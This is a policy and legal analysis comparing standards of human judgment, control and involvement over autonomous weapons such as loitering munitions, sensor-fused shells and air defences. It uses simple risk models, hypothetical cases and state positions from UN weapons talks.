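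Reports were similarly confused about which drones India used to attack Pakistani air defences in May 2025. Nautiyal (2025), in *India’s Harpy Drones target enemy radar systems in Pakistan*, reported that India had used the Harpy. Press clippings collected by DRDO (2025), India's defence research agency, name the Harop instead. Pakistan's military said it had neutralised 25 Indian drones over several cities, and The Express Tribune's *Drones sent by India and downed by Pakistan were Israeli-made Harop* (2025) also identified them as Harops. Official sources had not confirmed which systems India used, according to SSPC (2025), an Indian research group. Operators probably chose the targets on video if the drones were Harops, but software may have chosen which radars to hit, in or near large cities, if they were Harpys.

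The most specific claim of a fully autonomous attack comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company. In June 2026 he told *New Scientist* about a test two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near the heavily contested town of Chasiv Yar. Ten quadcopters reportedly flew to the front, switched to "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found in a set area, with no video feed or other link. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

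Nobody watched the strikes through the drones' cameras. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones sent afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the people running the test concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. That is plausible, but artillery and piloted drones also kill soldiers at the front. Kokhanovskyy says his company has not repeated the test, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

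If his description is accurate, the target profile was a bigger problem than the missing link. A profile that includes everyone cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian, or from a soldier who is surrendering. Sending ten such drones at once is also dangerous, because the first explosion may wound soldiers too badly to fight. The law then protects those soldiers, but the other nine drones would still treat them as targets.

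Armed forces have continued to move in this direction. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with autonomously guided drones, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The drones that struck Kyiv may not have chosen their own targets, since autonomous guidance can also mean flying to a preset location without satellite navigation. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard said that both sides were capable of full autonomy but did not use it widely.

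According to an article in Small Wars Journal, drones without a communications link may leave few operator logs or video recordings, which makes it harder to check whether an attack was lawful. The munition also destroys its own memory when it explodes. Armies could partly solve this by recording the target profile, search area and time limit before launch. Investigators would then know what the drone was authorized to attack, but they still wouldn't know what its sensors had detected.

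### How area and time change the risk

A longer search over a larger area gives more protected objects a chance to appear. A simple model shows how quickly the risk can grow. Let *r* be the number of protected objects matching the target profile that appear per square kilometre per hour, *A* the search area in square kilometres and *t* the search time in hours. The expected number of appearances is *rAt*. If they occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance that none occurs is exp(−*rAt*), so the chance of at least one is:

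1 − exp(−*rAt*)

Suppose that *r* is 0.002. In a half-hour search of 50 square kilometres, the expected number of appearances is 0.05, and the chance of at least one is about 5%. In a six-hour search of 400 square kilometres, the expected number is 4.8, and the chance of at least one is about 99%. A search of the larger area would have to end in under four minutes to keep the chance at 5%.

Nobody has measured *r* for a real battlefield, and it could easily be ten times higher or lower:

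| Appearances per km² per hour | 50 km² for half an hour | 400 km² for six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.5% | 38% |
| 0.002 | 5% | 99% |
| 0.02 | 39% | Over 99.9% |

The small search at the highest rate is about as risky as the large one at the lowest rate. A treaty that limited only area and time could therefore allow a dangerous search near a town while forbidding a safer one over empty sea. The rate also depends on the target profile. A library of military radar signals should produce fewer false matches than a profile covering any large vehicle.

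The model makes several assumptions:

- The user has checked the area and found no protected objects there at the start. This matters most for very short searches, like those of the sensor-fused submunitions, where new arrivals add almost nothing to the risk.
- The rate stays constant. Real traffic varies with the time of day, and people may flee into the search area because of the fighting.
- Objects appear independently. Ambulances travelling in a convoy appear together, so for the same average number the chance of seeing any is lower, but more people may be at risk when they do appear.
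- The munition can detect matches anywhere in the area at any time. A drone with a narrow camera view would miss many of them.

The formula also gives the chance that a protected object appears, which is higher than the chance that the munition hits one. A loitering munition strikes only once, and it may find a real target first. If lawful targets appear at rate *q* and the munition strikes the first match, the chance that it hits a protected object is:

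*r* / (*r* + *q*) × [1 − exp(−(*r* + *q*)*At*)]

With *r* at 0.002 and ten lawful targets for every protected match, the chance is about 4% for the small search and 9% for the large one. With ten protected matches for every lawful target, the chances are about 5% and 90%. A long search is therefore most dangerous where lawful targets are scarce, which is also where a commander is most likely to want one.

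IHL sets no maximum percentage, and even a 5% risk could be unlawful if a short delay would remove it. The calculation helps a commander see which limit would reduce the risk most.

### One munition in three settings

Suppose an army has a loitering munition with a camera and a target profile for mobile missile launchers, which a civilian crane lorry might resemble. The army can use the munition in three ways. An operator can approve each target on video. The munition can search 50 square kilometres for half an hour by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Or it can search 400 square kilometres for six hours with no communications link. These three uses correspond roughly to the usual labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", which The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* defines by whether a person authorises, supervises or does neither.

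| Standard | Operator approval | Half-hour search with a link | Six-hour search without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control as approval | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Control as supervision | Allowed | Allowed if the operator has time to act | Forbidden |
| Control over effects | Allowed if the user can limit the effects | Depends mainly on the surroundings | Allowed only where false matches are very rare |
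| American judgment | Allowed | Allowed if officials find it appropriate | Allowed if officials find it appropriate |
| British involvement | Allowed | Allowed if officials find it appropriate | Allowed if officials find it appropriate |

The approval reading rules out any autonomous search, however short. Bode and Watts come close to this position. They want states to keep "real-time, direct human assessment" of specific targeting decisions, although they also propose limits on duration and area. The advantage of approval is that a person can notice that the supposed launcher is a crane. But the rule would forbid a half-hour search of an empty desert, and it might also prohibit some existing missiles. RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* quotes the analyst Justin Bronk as saying that Brimstone, a British-supplied missile, can find and destroy vehicles by itself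 within a grid assigned by its operators.

Under the supervision reading, a link to an operator matters more than the length of the search. A six-hour search would be acceptable if an operator could watch and stop the munition throughout, while a half-hour search without a link would not. This reading seems too permissive about long searches, because people are poor at monitoring machines that rarely need correcting. A crew might do better by splitting the six hours into three two-hour shifts, or by using software that alerts the operator before each dive and allows time for a veto.

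A requirement for control over effects could permit or rule out a search, depending on the rate of protected matches. At a rate of 0.002, the half-hour search might be acceptable if the target were important and the army had checked the area, but the six-hour search would be very hard to defend. At a hundredth of that rate, perhaps far out at sea with a profile for warships, the six-hour search would have about the same 5% chance of a protected match as the half-hour search on land. A user could then have a good case for the six-hour search without a link, but would need evidence for the low rate, and that evidence would get older as the search went on.

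"Appropriate" judgment or involvement sets no specific limit on area or time. The American requirement that a weapon keep to its commander's intended time and area would allow either autonomous search, provided that the munition reliably stopped when it should. Under the British policy, setting the boundaries of the 400 square kilometres could count as involvement. Officials in either country could still reject the six-hour search as inappropriate, probably for the same reasons as someone applying control over effects, such as civilian traffic or a vague target profile, but neither policy requires them to reject it for those reasons.

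The measures listed in the September text would lead a commander to consider the same factors, but they include no figures, so they do not determine whether six hours is too long.

### Constant care after launch

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I begins by requiring armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations. Norway relied on this duty in September when it argued that a decision before activation is not always enough. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, interprets the duty similarly. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes the view of the manual's experts that "constant" makes the duty a continuing one and requires awareness of the situation beyond the preparatory stage. The manual's rule concerns cyber operations, but it follows the same treaty language.

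Suppose that two hours into the six-hour search, the commander learns from a reconnaissance aircraft that crane lorries are entering the area to clear rubble from a bombed hospital. The commander could stop the munition if it had a link. Otherwise, the commander could do little for the next four hours except try to warn the drivers. Norway's argument is strongest here, because the commander could have chosen a shorter search or a munition with a link.

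Jensen, a law professor, makes the best case against requiring a person to do the reassessment. He argues that the rules on precautions require an analysis but do not require a human to perform it, and that autonomous systems may one day do it as well as people or better. He also argues that the people who design and use such a system must ensure that it can exercise constant care, and that they remain responsible because the duties of those who "plan or decide upon an attack" also apply to officers who order autonomous weapons into battle. He quotes a 2019 speech by the Pentagon's general counsel, who saw "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system".

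This is a reasonable reading of the treaty, but it helps only if the munition can detect what has changed. The Harpy breaks off when a radar stops transmitting, but this does not protect people who have moved next to a radar that is still transmitting. Engineers might train a munition with a camera to recognise and avoid crane lorries or ambulances. Even with better software, it could not detect that a ceasefire had begun, that friendly troops had captured the launcher or that the target no longer mattered, because that information is at headquarters and the munition has no communications link.

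Another objection is that constant care applies to military operations as a whole, so a commander can satisfy it without being able to recall every munition. Nobody can recall an ordinary shell either, and the commander can still take care by choosing a quiet area, a narrow target profile and a short search. This is a good argument against the view that constant care always requires a communications link. It also implies that a commander who gives up the link must accept tighter limits on how long the munition searches.

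An army that cannot keep a link could replace the six-hour search with twelve half-hour searches of the same area. This would reduce the risk only if someone checked the area again before each launch and kept the next munition on the ground when the crane lorries arrived. If a new munition took over each time without a check, the expected number of protected objects appearing over the six hours would still be 4.8.

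## Whether any weapon passes one standard and fails another

Some weapons pass one standard and fail another, mainly when "control" means that a person must approve each target or be able to stop the weapon. The table applies the standards to three weapons when they attack without anyone approving the individual target. "Barred" means the standard rules out this use everywhere, even over an empty desert. "Conditional" means the standard adds limits that could change where or how an army uses the weapon. "Allowed" means the standard adds little in practice to the duties armies already have under IHL.

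| Standard | Sensor-fused shell | Air defence in automatic mode | Loitering munition searching by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| American judgment | Allowed | Conditional: the crew must understand the weapon's mode and status | Conditional: officials must accept the length and area of the search |
| British involvement | Allowed | Conditional: the crew must set suitable parameters | Conditional: officials must accept the length and area of the search |
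| Control as approval | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Control as supervision | Barred | Conditional: the crew must be able to stop it in time | Conditional: an operator needs a working link and time to act |
| Control over effects | Conditional: depends on what is in the search circle | Conditional: depends on other air traffic | Conditional: depends on area, time and what else matches the target profile |

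The American and British standards lead to much the same result for each of the three weapons. A weapon is barred outright only when control is taken to mean approval or supervision, not control over effects.

A rule requiring a person to approve each target would restrict some weapons more than others. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, and an operator can guide many loitering munitions by video, so the rule would only prevent their autonomous use. A BONUS shell has no mode that allows such approval, so the rule would ban it completely.

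Two standards can both be "conditional" and still give different results for the same attack. If an army has no recent information about civilian traffic, a six-hour search fails the test of control over effects, but American officials might still accept it. That attack would probably violate the duty to take precautions anyway, so the choice of standard would not affect whether it was lawful. Some people think the choice of standard generally makes no difference to whether an attack is lawful.

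### The argument that the standards are equivalent

People who disagree about much else have said that the choice of term matters little. Scharre (2017) told diplomats at the UN that "the specific term is less important" than continuing to work out what role people should have. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, said that the terms control, judgment and intervention all express the need for meaningful and appropriate human decisions, according to Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems*. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, calls the policies of Australia's partners "three policy formulations, one legal substrate".

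The legal version of the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each standard serves only to make people comply with IHL.
2. IHL is the same whichever word a government uses.
3. Therefore the same weapons are lawful under every standard.

Israel accepts the first premise. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the GGE in September that judgment and control are "not themselves a standalone rule of IHL", only possible means of complying with it. It wanted the text to focus on the legal outcome and leave open how people reach it. Australia and Türkiye took similar positions.

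Others want human control for additional reasons. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that it must also help hold people accountable and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. Panama spoke in September of a "dangerous moral red line". Human Rights Watch quotes the Holy See's view that "prudential judgement cannot be put into algorithms". If any of these reasons is sound, a weapon could follow every rule on targeting and still be unacceptable. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, accepts that autonomous weapons do not inherently violate the law of war, but recommends meaningful human control as an additional standard because these weapons differ fundamentally from all earlier ones.

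The first premise isn't quite true even of the American standard. The Pentagon's directive is meant to prevent force against anyone commanders did not intend to target, including their own troops. IHL mainly protects civilians and people who are out of the fight, and it has few rules about accidentally shooting down a friendly jet. An air defence system that never endangered civilians but often fired at friendly aircraft could be lawful under IHL and still fail the directive.

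The conclusion also does not follow from the premises, because a rule can forbid things that do no harm to the purpose it serves. A speed limit exists for safety, but it also forbids some safe driving. Similarly, a state could require a stop command on every drone purely to make IHL violations less likely, and the requirement would rule out some drones that people could have used lawfully. The conclusion follows only if each standard requires exactly what IHL requires, which Israel and Türkiye assume but supporters of a stricter treaty do not have to.

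The second premise is partly true. The basic rules of distinction and proportionality bind every state, but the United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined Additional Protocol I, so its detailed wording does not bind them as a treaty. Governments also interpret the same rules differently. In a draft resolution, a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE, 2022) concluded that the principle of precaution requires users to be capable of "adjusting or nullifying the effects" of an autonomous weapon if necessary. The United States thinks the law requires intervention only where feasible.

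Two governments could therefore disagree about whether a drone without a radio link is lawful, and both could cite the rule on precautions. They would still disagree if they used the same word for the human role. This undermines the conclusion that every government permits the same weapons, but it supports the narrower claim that their choice of word doesn't divide them. A text on the PACE website lists "appropriate levels of human judgement" as one of several levels of human control, so the assembly seems to have combined the vocabularies without difficulty.

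### Heather Roff's comparison of the two wordings

In a December 2016 paper for CCW delegates, Roff compared meaningful human control with the American wording. Canada's defence ministry supported the work. In a later essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she wrote that the two positions are "essentially saying the same thing".

Roff's comparison starts from who has legal duties. The Pentagon's law of war manual assigns the duties of distinction and proportionality to persons, because a weapon cannot have obligations. Meaningful human control also places these duties on people. She then connects both ideas to two older terms in American military doctrine. Positive control means ensuring that forces carry out authorised instructions, and negative control means preventing unauthorised use. Commanders achieve both through ranks, rules and procedures, and they may delegate particular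 tasks to others.

She gives the example of an aircraft that flies to a set location by itself, assesses the threats there, picks a munition, fires it and returns home. She thinks this aircraft could be entirely permissible under both meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment, and might also pass a legal review, but that this depends on the details.

This is good evidence that the two phrases can have the same structure, but standards with the same structure can still permit different weapons. A drone that hunts radars for twelve hours without a communications link could satisfy both doctrinal terms, because it attacks what its commander ordered and a timer stops it from going further. The remaining question is how much a commander may delegate to a machine. Roff calls this "the rub" and leaves it open, and governments disagree about it.

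Roff's view is stricter than the slogan suggests. According to Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016), she argued in her December paper that autonomous weapons must be seriously limited if commanders are to keep making the judgments that IHL requires. She also argued that weapons capable of learning are unacceptable, because commanders would struggle to know their likely effects. The Pentagon's directive does not exclude such weapons. Roff therefore equates meaningful human control with what she thinks human judgment requires, which may be more than the Pentagon asks for in practice.

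Her essay's claim that the concept never required physical control over weapons may also conflict with her earlier work. In April 2016, she and Richard Moyes of Article 36 presented the group's paper *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, which included "a potential for timely intervention" among the elements of control. The paper placed control before, during and after the use of a weapon, so intervention could mean calling off the next launch or ending a mission, which would be compatible with her essay. The two conflict if intervention means stopping a particular drone in flight.

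Roff also distinguishes meaningful human control from a legal review. A review determines whether people can use the weapon in accordance with IHL, while she sees meaningful human control as a wider set of considerations that could include new rules. So she agrees that the two wordings match, but her reason is not that both merely repeat IHL.

### The argument that control is stricter

The opposing argument also has two premises:

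1. Control includes the power to intervene after activation.
2. Some weapons that people can use in compliance with IHL do not give them that power.
3. Therefore a control standard bars some weapons that IHL permits.

The first premise came up in 2025, when, according to Reaching Critical Will, the GGE's chair asked delegates whether people can sometimes exercise judgment and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target. By September 2026 many supporters of "human control" had answered yes. Norway, which fought to keep the phrase, said it does not necessarily mean constant direct control and that the form of control varies with context. Canada and the ICRC also accepted indirect control. ICRAC, the network of academics that wants a rapid means of aborting every attack, is one of the few participants that clearly both accept the premise and support the standard.

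Israel feared that the phrase "human control" implied ongoing control, though it admitted that this was not the only possible reading. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani make a related argument in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), writing that a rigid requirement could force operators to stay in manual mode and slow their response to fast threats. Governments that reject "human control" are therefore often objecting to a meaning that its main supporters say they do not intend.

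The worry is still reasonable, because a court that interprets a treaty in twenty years may give more weight to its words than to what Norway's delegate said about them. In a 2026 paper on human control of autonomous weapons, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme*, the German parliament's research service lists monitoring and effective means of intervention among its criteria for control. Readers who start from such a list could easily conclude that a weapon is not under human control if nobody can stop it.

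The second premise is easier to defend. Gunners lawfully fire ordinary shells that they cannot recall, and BONUS adds only a few seconds of search to a similar flight. The German paper also states that autonomous weapons do not violate international law as such. A strict reading of the Council of Europe committee's draft contradicts the premise, but it would also make ordinary artillery unlawful, which the committee surely did not intend. Even if that reading were correct, it would not show that the word "control" matters, because a weapon without a stop command would then violate IHL and be unlawful under a judgment standard too.

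The argument shows only that control is stricter than IHL. Showing that control is also stricter than judgment requires the further premise that a judgment standard does not itself require the power to intervene. The American standard does not require that power, because the directive explicitly covers weapons that nobody can stop after activation and provides a way to approve them. Mako and Al-Thani therefore overstate the standard when they write that commanders and operators must be able to "understand, intervene in, and override system functions when necessary".

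In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Good faith and care describe how people behave, so no weapon could fail this standard because of its design. A careful officer might decline to use a badly designed drone, but the standard would not cover an army's decision to buy it. The directive is stronger because it requires designers to make judgment possible.

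The argument that the standards permit different weapons therefore works if "control" means approval or supervision, but not if it means control over effects, because control over effects does not include the power to intervene.

### A radar-hunting drone with no link for twelve hours

Suppose an army builds a version of the Harpy with more fuel. It searches a fixed area for twelve hours, has no communications link and dives only onto signals from one type of military radar. A timer ends the mission.

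The approval and supervision readings bar this drone everywhere, but the American and British standards allow it if officials consider one decision at launch appropriate for a twelve-hour search.

Under control over effects, the user has to consider what might go wrong during those hours. The enemy might park a radar beside a clinic, for example. Suppose the army has checked the area and wants no more than a 5% chance that an unlawful target of this kind appears during the mission. If such targets appear independently and at a steady rate, the army needs good grounds to believe that the area produces fewer than one every ten days or so:

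12 hours ÷ −ln(0.95) ≈ 234 hours

An army might have such grounds if it were hunting warships' radars in a remote part of the ocean, but probably not near a front line, where crews often move their radars to survive.

An American official could reject the same flight over land as inappropriate, and the duty to take precautions should lead to the same result. But the official would have to work out what evidence to ask for, which a requirement of control over effects specifies.

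Ireland's proposal to keep human judgment effective throughout a weapon's operation would have distinguished more clearly between land and remote ocean. On Norway's reading, the drone would probably fail over land, because the law there is very likely to require a new judgment at some point in twelve hours, but it might pass in the remote ocean.

### A weapon that revises its own target profile

Suppose a drone starts with a target profile for tanks. During the mission, its software detects that fuel lorries often travel with tanks and adds lorries to the profile. An operator watches the video and can veto each strike.

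A rule that requires only supervision could allow this drone, as long as the operator had a clear enough picture and enough time to stop it if it turned towards a civilian lorry. The drone would probably fail the American standard, because testers could not show that it would behave as its users intended. It would also fail a standard that requires control over effects, unless its makers could prove that the changes would stay within known limits. It would probably fail the British policy too, because that policy requires people to understand the systems they use.

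Neither supervision nor judgment is the stricter standard for every weapon. A supervision standard rules out a predictable drone that nobody can recall but permits an unpredictable one that somebody can, while a judgment standard does the opposite. A government therefore could not rule out both drones just by choosing the "stronger" word. ICRAC's proposal covers both because it requires the ability to abort as well as information about the target and its surroundings.

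Under either wording, Roff's 2016 paper would exclude the drone if it learns, and the ICRC would probably want it banned as unpredictable. The September text covers such a drone with a separate measure against material changes to a weapon's mission parameters without human authorisation. Israel objected that software may lawfully update itself within limits people have already set.

Israel has a point about updates that only narrow the target profile. Suppose the software learns that one vehicle shape produces many false matches and stops attacking that shape. Such changes make the drone less likely to hit a civilian, so requiring a person's permission in the middle of the mission would be odd. A rule could let software remove targets from the profile without approval but require a person to approve any additions. Israel's wording would also have allowed the software to add targets, provided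 the additions did not violate IHL, so the operator would have had to trust the software to make that legal assessment.

### A drone that attacks people for ten minutes

Suppose an army has watched an enemy trench for days and seen only soldiers there. It sends a drone that will attack any person within a small area around the trench and shut down after ten minutes.

The limits on area and time make it unlikely that a civilian will wander in, but they do much less to protect soldiers who surrender or are disabled by wounds, since soldiers can become protected without moving. If there are twenty soldiers in the trench and each has a 1% chance of becoming protected before the drone strikes, the chance that at least one does is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). In a real assault, each soldier's chance could easily be far higher than 1%. The drone might strike somebody else, but nothing in its target profile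 would make it avoid the protected soldier.

A standard requiring control over effects would therefore forbid almost every realistic use of this drone. A standard requiring supervision might allow it if an operator could recognise a surrender on video and stop the dive in time. The American directive would require senior officials to review the drone, but they could approve it. The British policy has no fixed rule against it either.

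A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would settle the case whatever word a treaty used. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026) calls for states to return to a specific prohibition. The disagreement about this drone is mostly over whether to add that prohibition.

A small area and a short time can also make the drone look more acceptable than it is. Duration matters less than how quickly a lawful target can become unlawful, which might take hours for a tank but takes a second or two for a soldier. An official who considers duration the main danger of autonomy might still approve ten minutes without much hesitation.

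### Identical drones with and without a stop command

For the last case, suppose two loitering munitions have the same airframe, camera, software and target profile. Both will search the same empty valley for half an hour. Only one has a radio receiver that lets an operator stop it.

This is the clearest test because the two drones differ in only one feature. The supervision reading allows the first drone if someone is ready to use the stop command, and bars the second. A treaty that adopted this reading would make a drone's legality depend on a fairly cheap radio part. The approval reading bars both drones. Control over effects allows both if the valley is as empty as the army believes. The American and British standards can also allow both, though the Pentagon's separate principles for AI might exclude an AI-guided drone that cannot be stopped and does not shut itself down.

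Whether that is sensible depends on what the radio adds. If the drone sends video, an operator may notice a shepherd in the valley. If it can only receive commands, headquarters can still stop it when a ceasefire begins or friendly troops enter the valley. The radio adds much less if the stop command works in tests but fails under jamming, or if one operator is watching forty drones. A rule based only on whether the drone had a stop command would treat all of these cases the same.

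IHL can also favour the first drone without banning the second. If an army has both, its duty to take precautions may require it to use the one it can stop.

Both drones would count as autonomous under the September text. Its characterisation, as quoted by EJIL: Talk!, covers systems capable of attacking "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A drone with a stop command can still attack if nobody uses the command, so a manufacturer could not avoid the rules by adding one.

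### Requirements on targets, timing and supervision

The outcomes of the four cases depend mainly on what a weapon may attack, how long and where it may search, and whether anyone can stop it. The next table compares what the main texts require on these points. The Geneva column describes the measures that delegates debated in September.

| | Pentagon directive | British policy | Geneva measures | ICRC proposals |
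|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | No type excluded; autonomous weapons that select people need senior review | No type excluded; people may set limits for each use | Limits on types of targets, with no type excluded | No people; only military objectives by nature |
| Timing and area | The weapon must keep to its users' intentions | No general limit; people may set limits for each use | Limits on duration, area and scale, without figures | Limits on duration, area and scale for each operation |
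| Supervision | Not always required | Real-time supervision or parameters set in advance | Ability to deactivate in time, or a mechanism that neutralises the weapon | Supervision and the ability to stop the weapon as far as feasible |

None of these standards binds armies under international law, and the November conference did not change that. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" in the conference's final report.

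If the proposals became law, the rule against targeting people would clearly ban a drone that can only hunt people, even if an army shortened its mission or added an operator. Limiting targets to military objectives by nature would be less drastic for most weapons. An army could keep a drone with a target profile for ordinary lorries, but would have to replace the profile.

Limits on time and area normally restrict how a weapon is used. If a treaty capped searches at one hour, the army with the twelve-hour radar-hunting drone could reset the timer. The drone might still lose most of its usefulness, because enemy crews could switch off their radars for an hour. A very short cap could therefore amount to a ban on drones that armies buy for long patrols, even if the treaty never mentions them. If the treaty sets no figures, the commander has to choose a limit, and a permissive commander may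 choose one that excludes nothing.

A strict requirement for a stop command would effectively ban weapons that cannot have one. Engineers can add a receiver to most drones, but a submunition that searches for only four seconds has no useful time to receive and obey a command. Air defence falls in between, because a stop command is easy to provide but a fast missile may leave no time to use it. The ICRC's phrase "as far as feasible" avoids such a ban but leaves a loophole.

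Testing requirements can also work as bans without naming any type of weapon. If a state must show that a drone will behave as intended everywhere the state might use it, a drone that learns during its mission may never pass. The same requirement could rule out small states' weapons if those states cannot afford enough tests. These limits come from a demand for predictability, which a treaty could attach to "judgment", "control" or "involvement".

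Officials who decide what is appropriate can also impose a ban. If the three American reviewers refused every autonomous weapon that targets people, the effect on the Pentagon's arsenal would be the same as under the ICRC's prohibition. But their successors could reverse that policy, whereas a country bound by a treaty would usually have to get it amended or withdraw.

### What armies have in service

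Governments that use different words have bought or built the same weapons. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) noted growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in a paper submitted in November for 42 parties to the CCW. France and Sweden, which built the BONUS shell together, joined the paper. The US Army buys BONUS under a standard of human judgment. Germany also joined the paper and has ordered SMArt 155, a shell that works in much the same way. Germany and Sweden, like the United States, operate Patriot. The American and British navies both have Phalanx, although the US standard is human judgment and the British standard is human involvement.

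If France or Sweden took "control" to mean that a human must approve each attack or always be able to intervene, it would have to give up the BONUS shell. That both countries keep it is fairly good evidence that neither reads the word that strictly. The evidence is not conclusive, because both acquired the shell long before they supported the 2025 phrase, the phrase does not bind them, and a government can support a principle without checking whether its own weapons comply.

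The ICRC said in September that the practical measures in the Geneva text reflect how armed forces already use weapons, including existing autonomous ones. If so, most armies could accept the measures without retiring any weapons. It also suggests that the measures would matter more for future weapons, such as long-range drones without communication links, than for those already in service.

The term a government uses isn't a reliable guide to its position either. Denmark joined the 2025 paper on judgment and control, then in September based its argument on the need for "some form of human involvement". Finland also joined the paper, but later opposed Ireland's attempt to keep human judgment effective throughout a weapon's operation. The 42 parties also endorsed separate prohibitions on some types of weapon, so they evidently did not consider the phrase sufficient by itself.

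Even the strictest reading, that a person must approve every target, can allow very little human thought, as Israel's use of targeting software shows. Mako and Al-Thani write that its Lavender system produced tens of thousands of potential human targets in the Gaza war, and that operators often spent only about twenty seconds on each one before authorising a strike. They cite a reported error rate of 10%. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a person authorised each strike. The process meets the approval rule if the rule is taken literally, but it would fail Article 36's demand for meaningful control if operators merely endorsed the software's choices. By contrast, an autonomous shell fired at tanks in an empty valley fails the approval rule even though it poses little danger to civilians.

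It is unclear whether any state has rejected or withdrawn a weapon because it failed the state's standard of human judgment, control or involvement. Governments often keep weapons reviews secret, and a manufacturer may drop a design before a formal review if officials say privately that they would not approve it. The lack of publicly known cases is therefore poor evidence that the standards have never stopped a weapon.

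The clearest cases of states withdrawing weapons followed rules about the weapons themselves. States that joined the 1997 mine ban had to give up anti-personnel mines, which are set off by their victims, and parties to the cluster munitions convention may not keep bombs like the CBU-105. Inspectors could apply both treaties without deciding how much human judgment was enough.

The closest example of a rule about the human role taking a weapon out of use comes from the American Patriot. In 2003 the Air Force ordered Patriot crews to get its authorisation for each engagement, which shows that requiring approval can disable a weapon without banning it. The earlier, undefined phrase "positive human control" had changed little. But commanders imposed the order in one war to protect friendly aircraft, so it does not show how a treaty would work.
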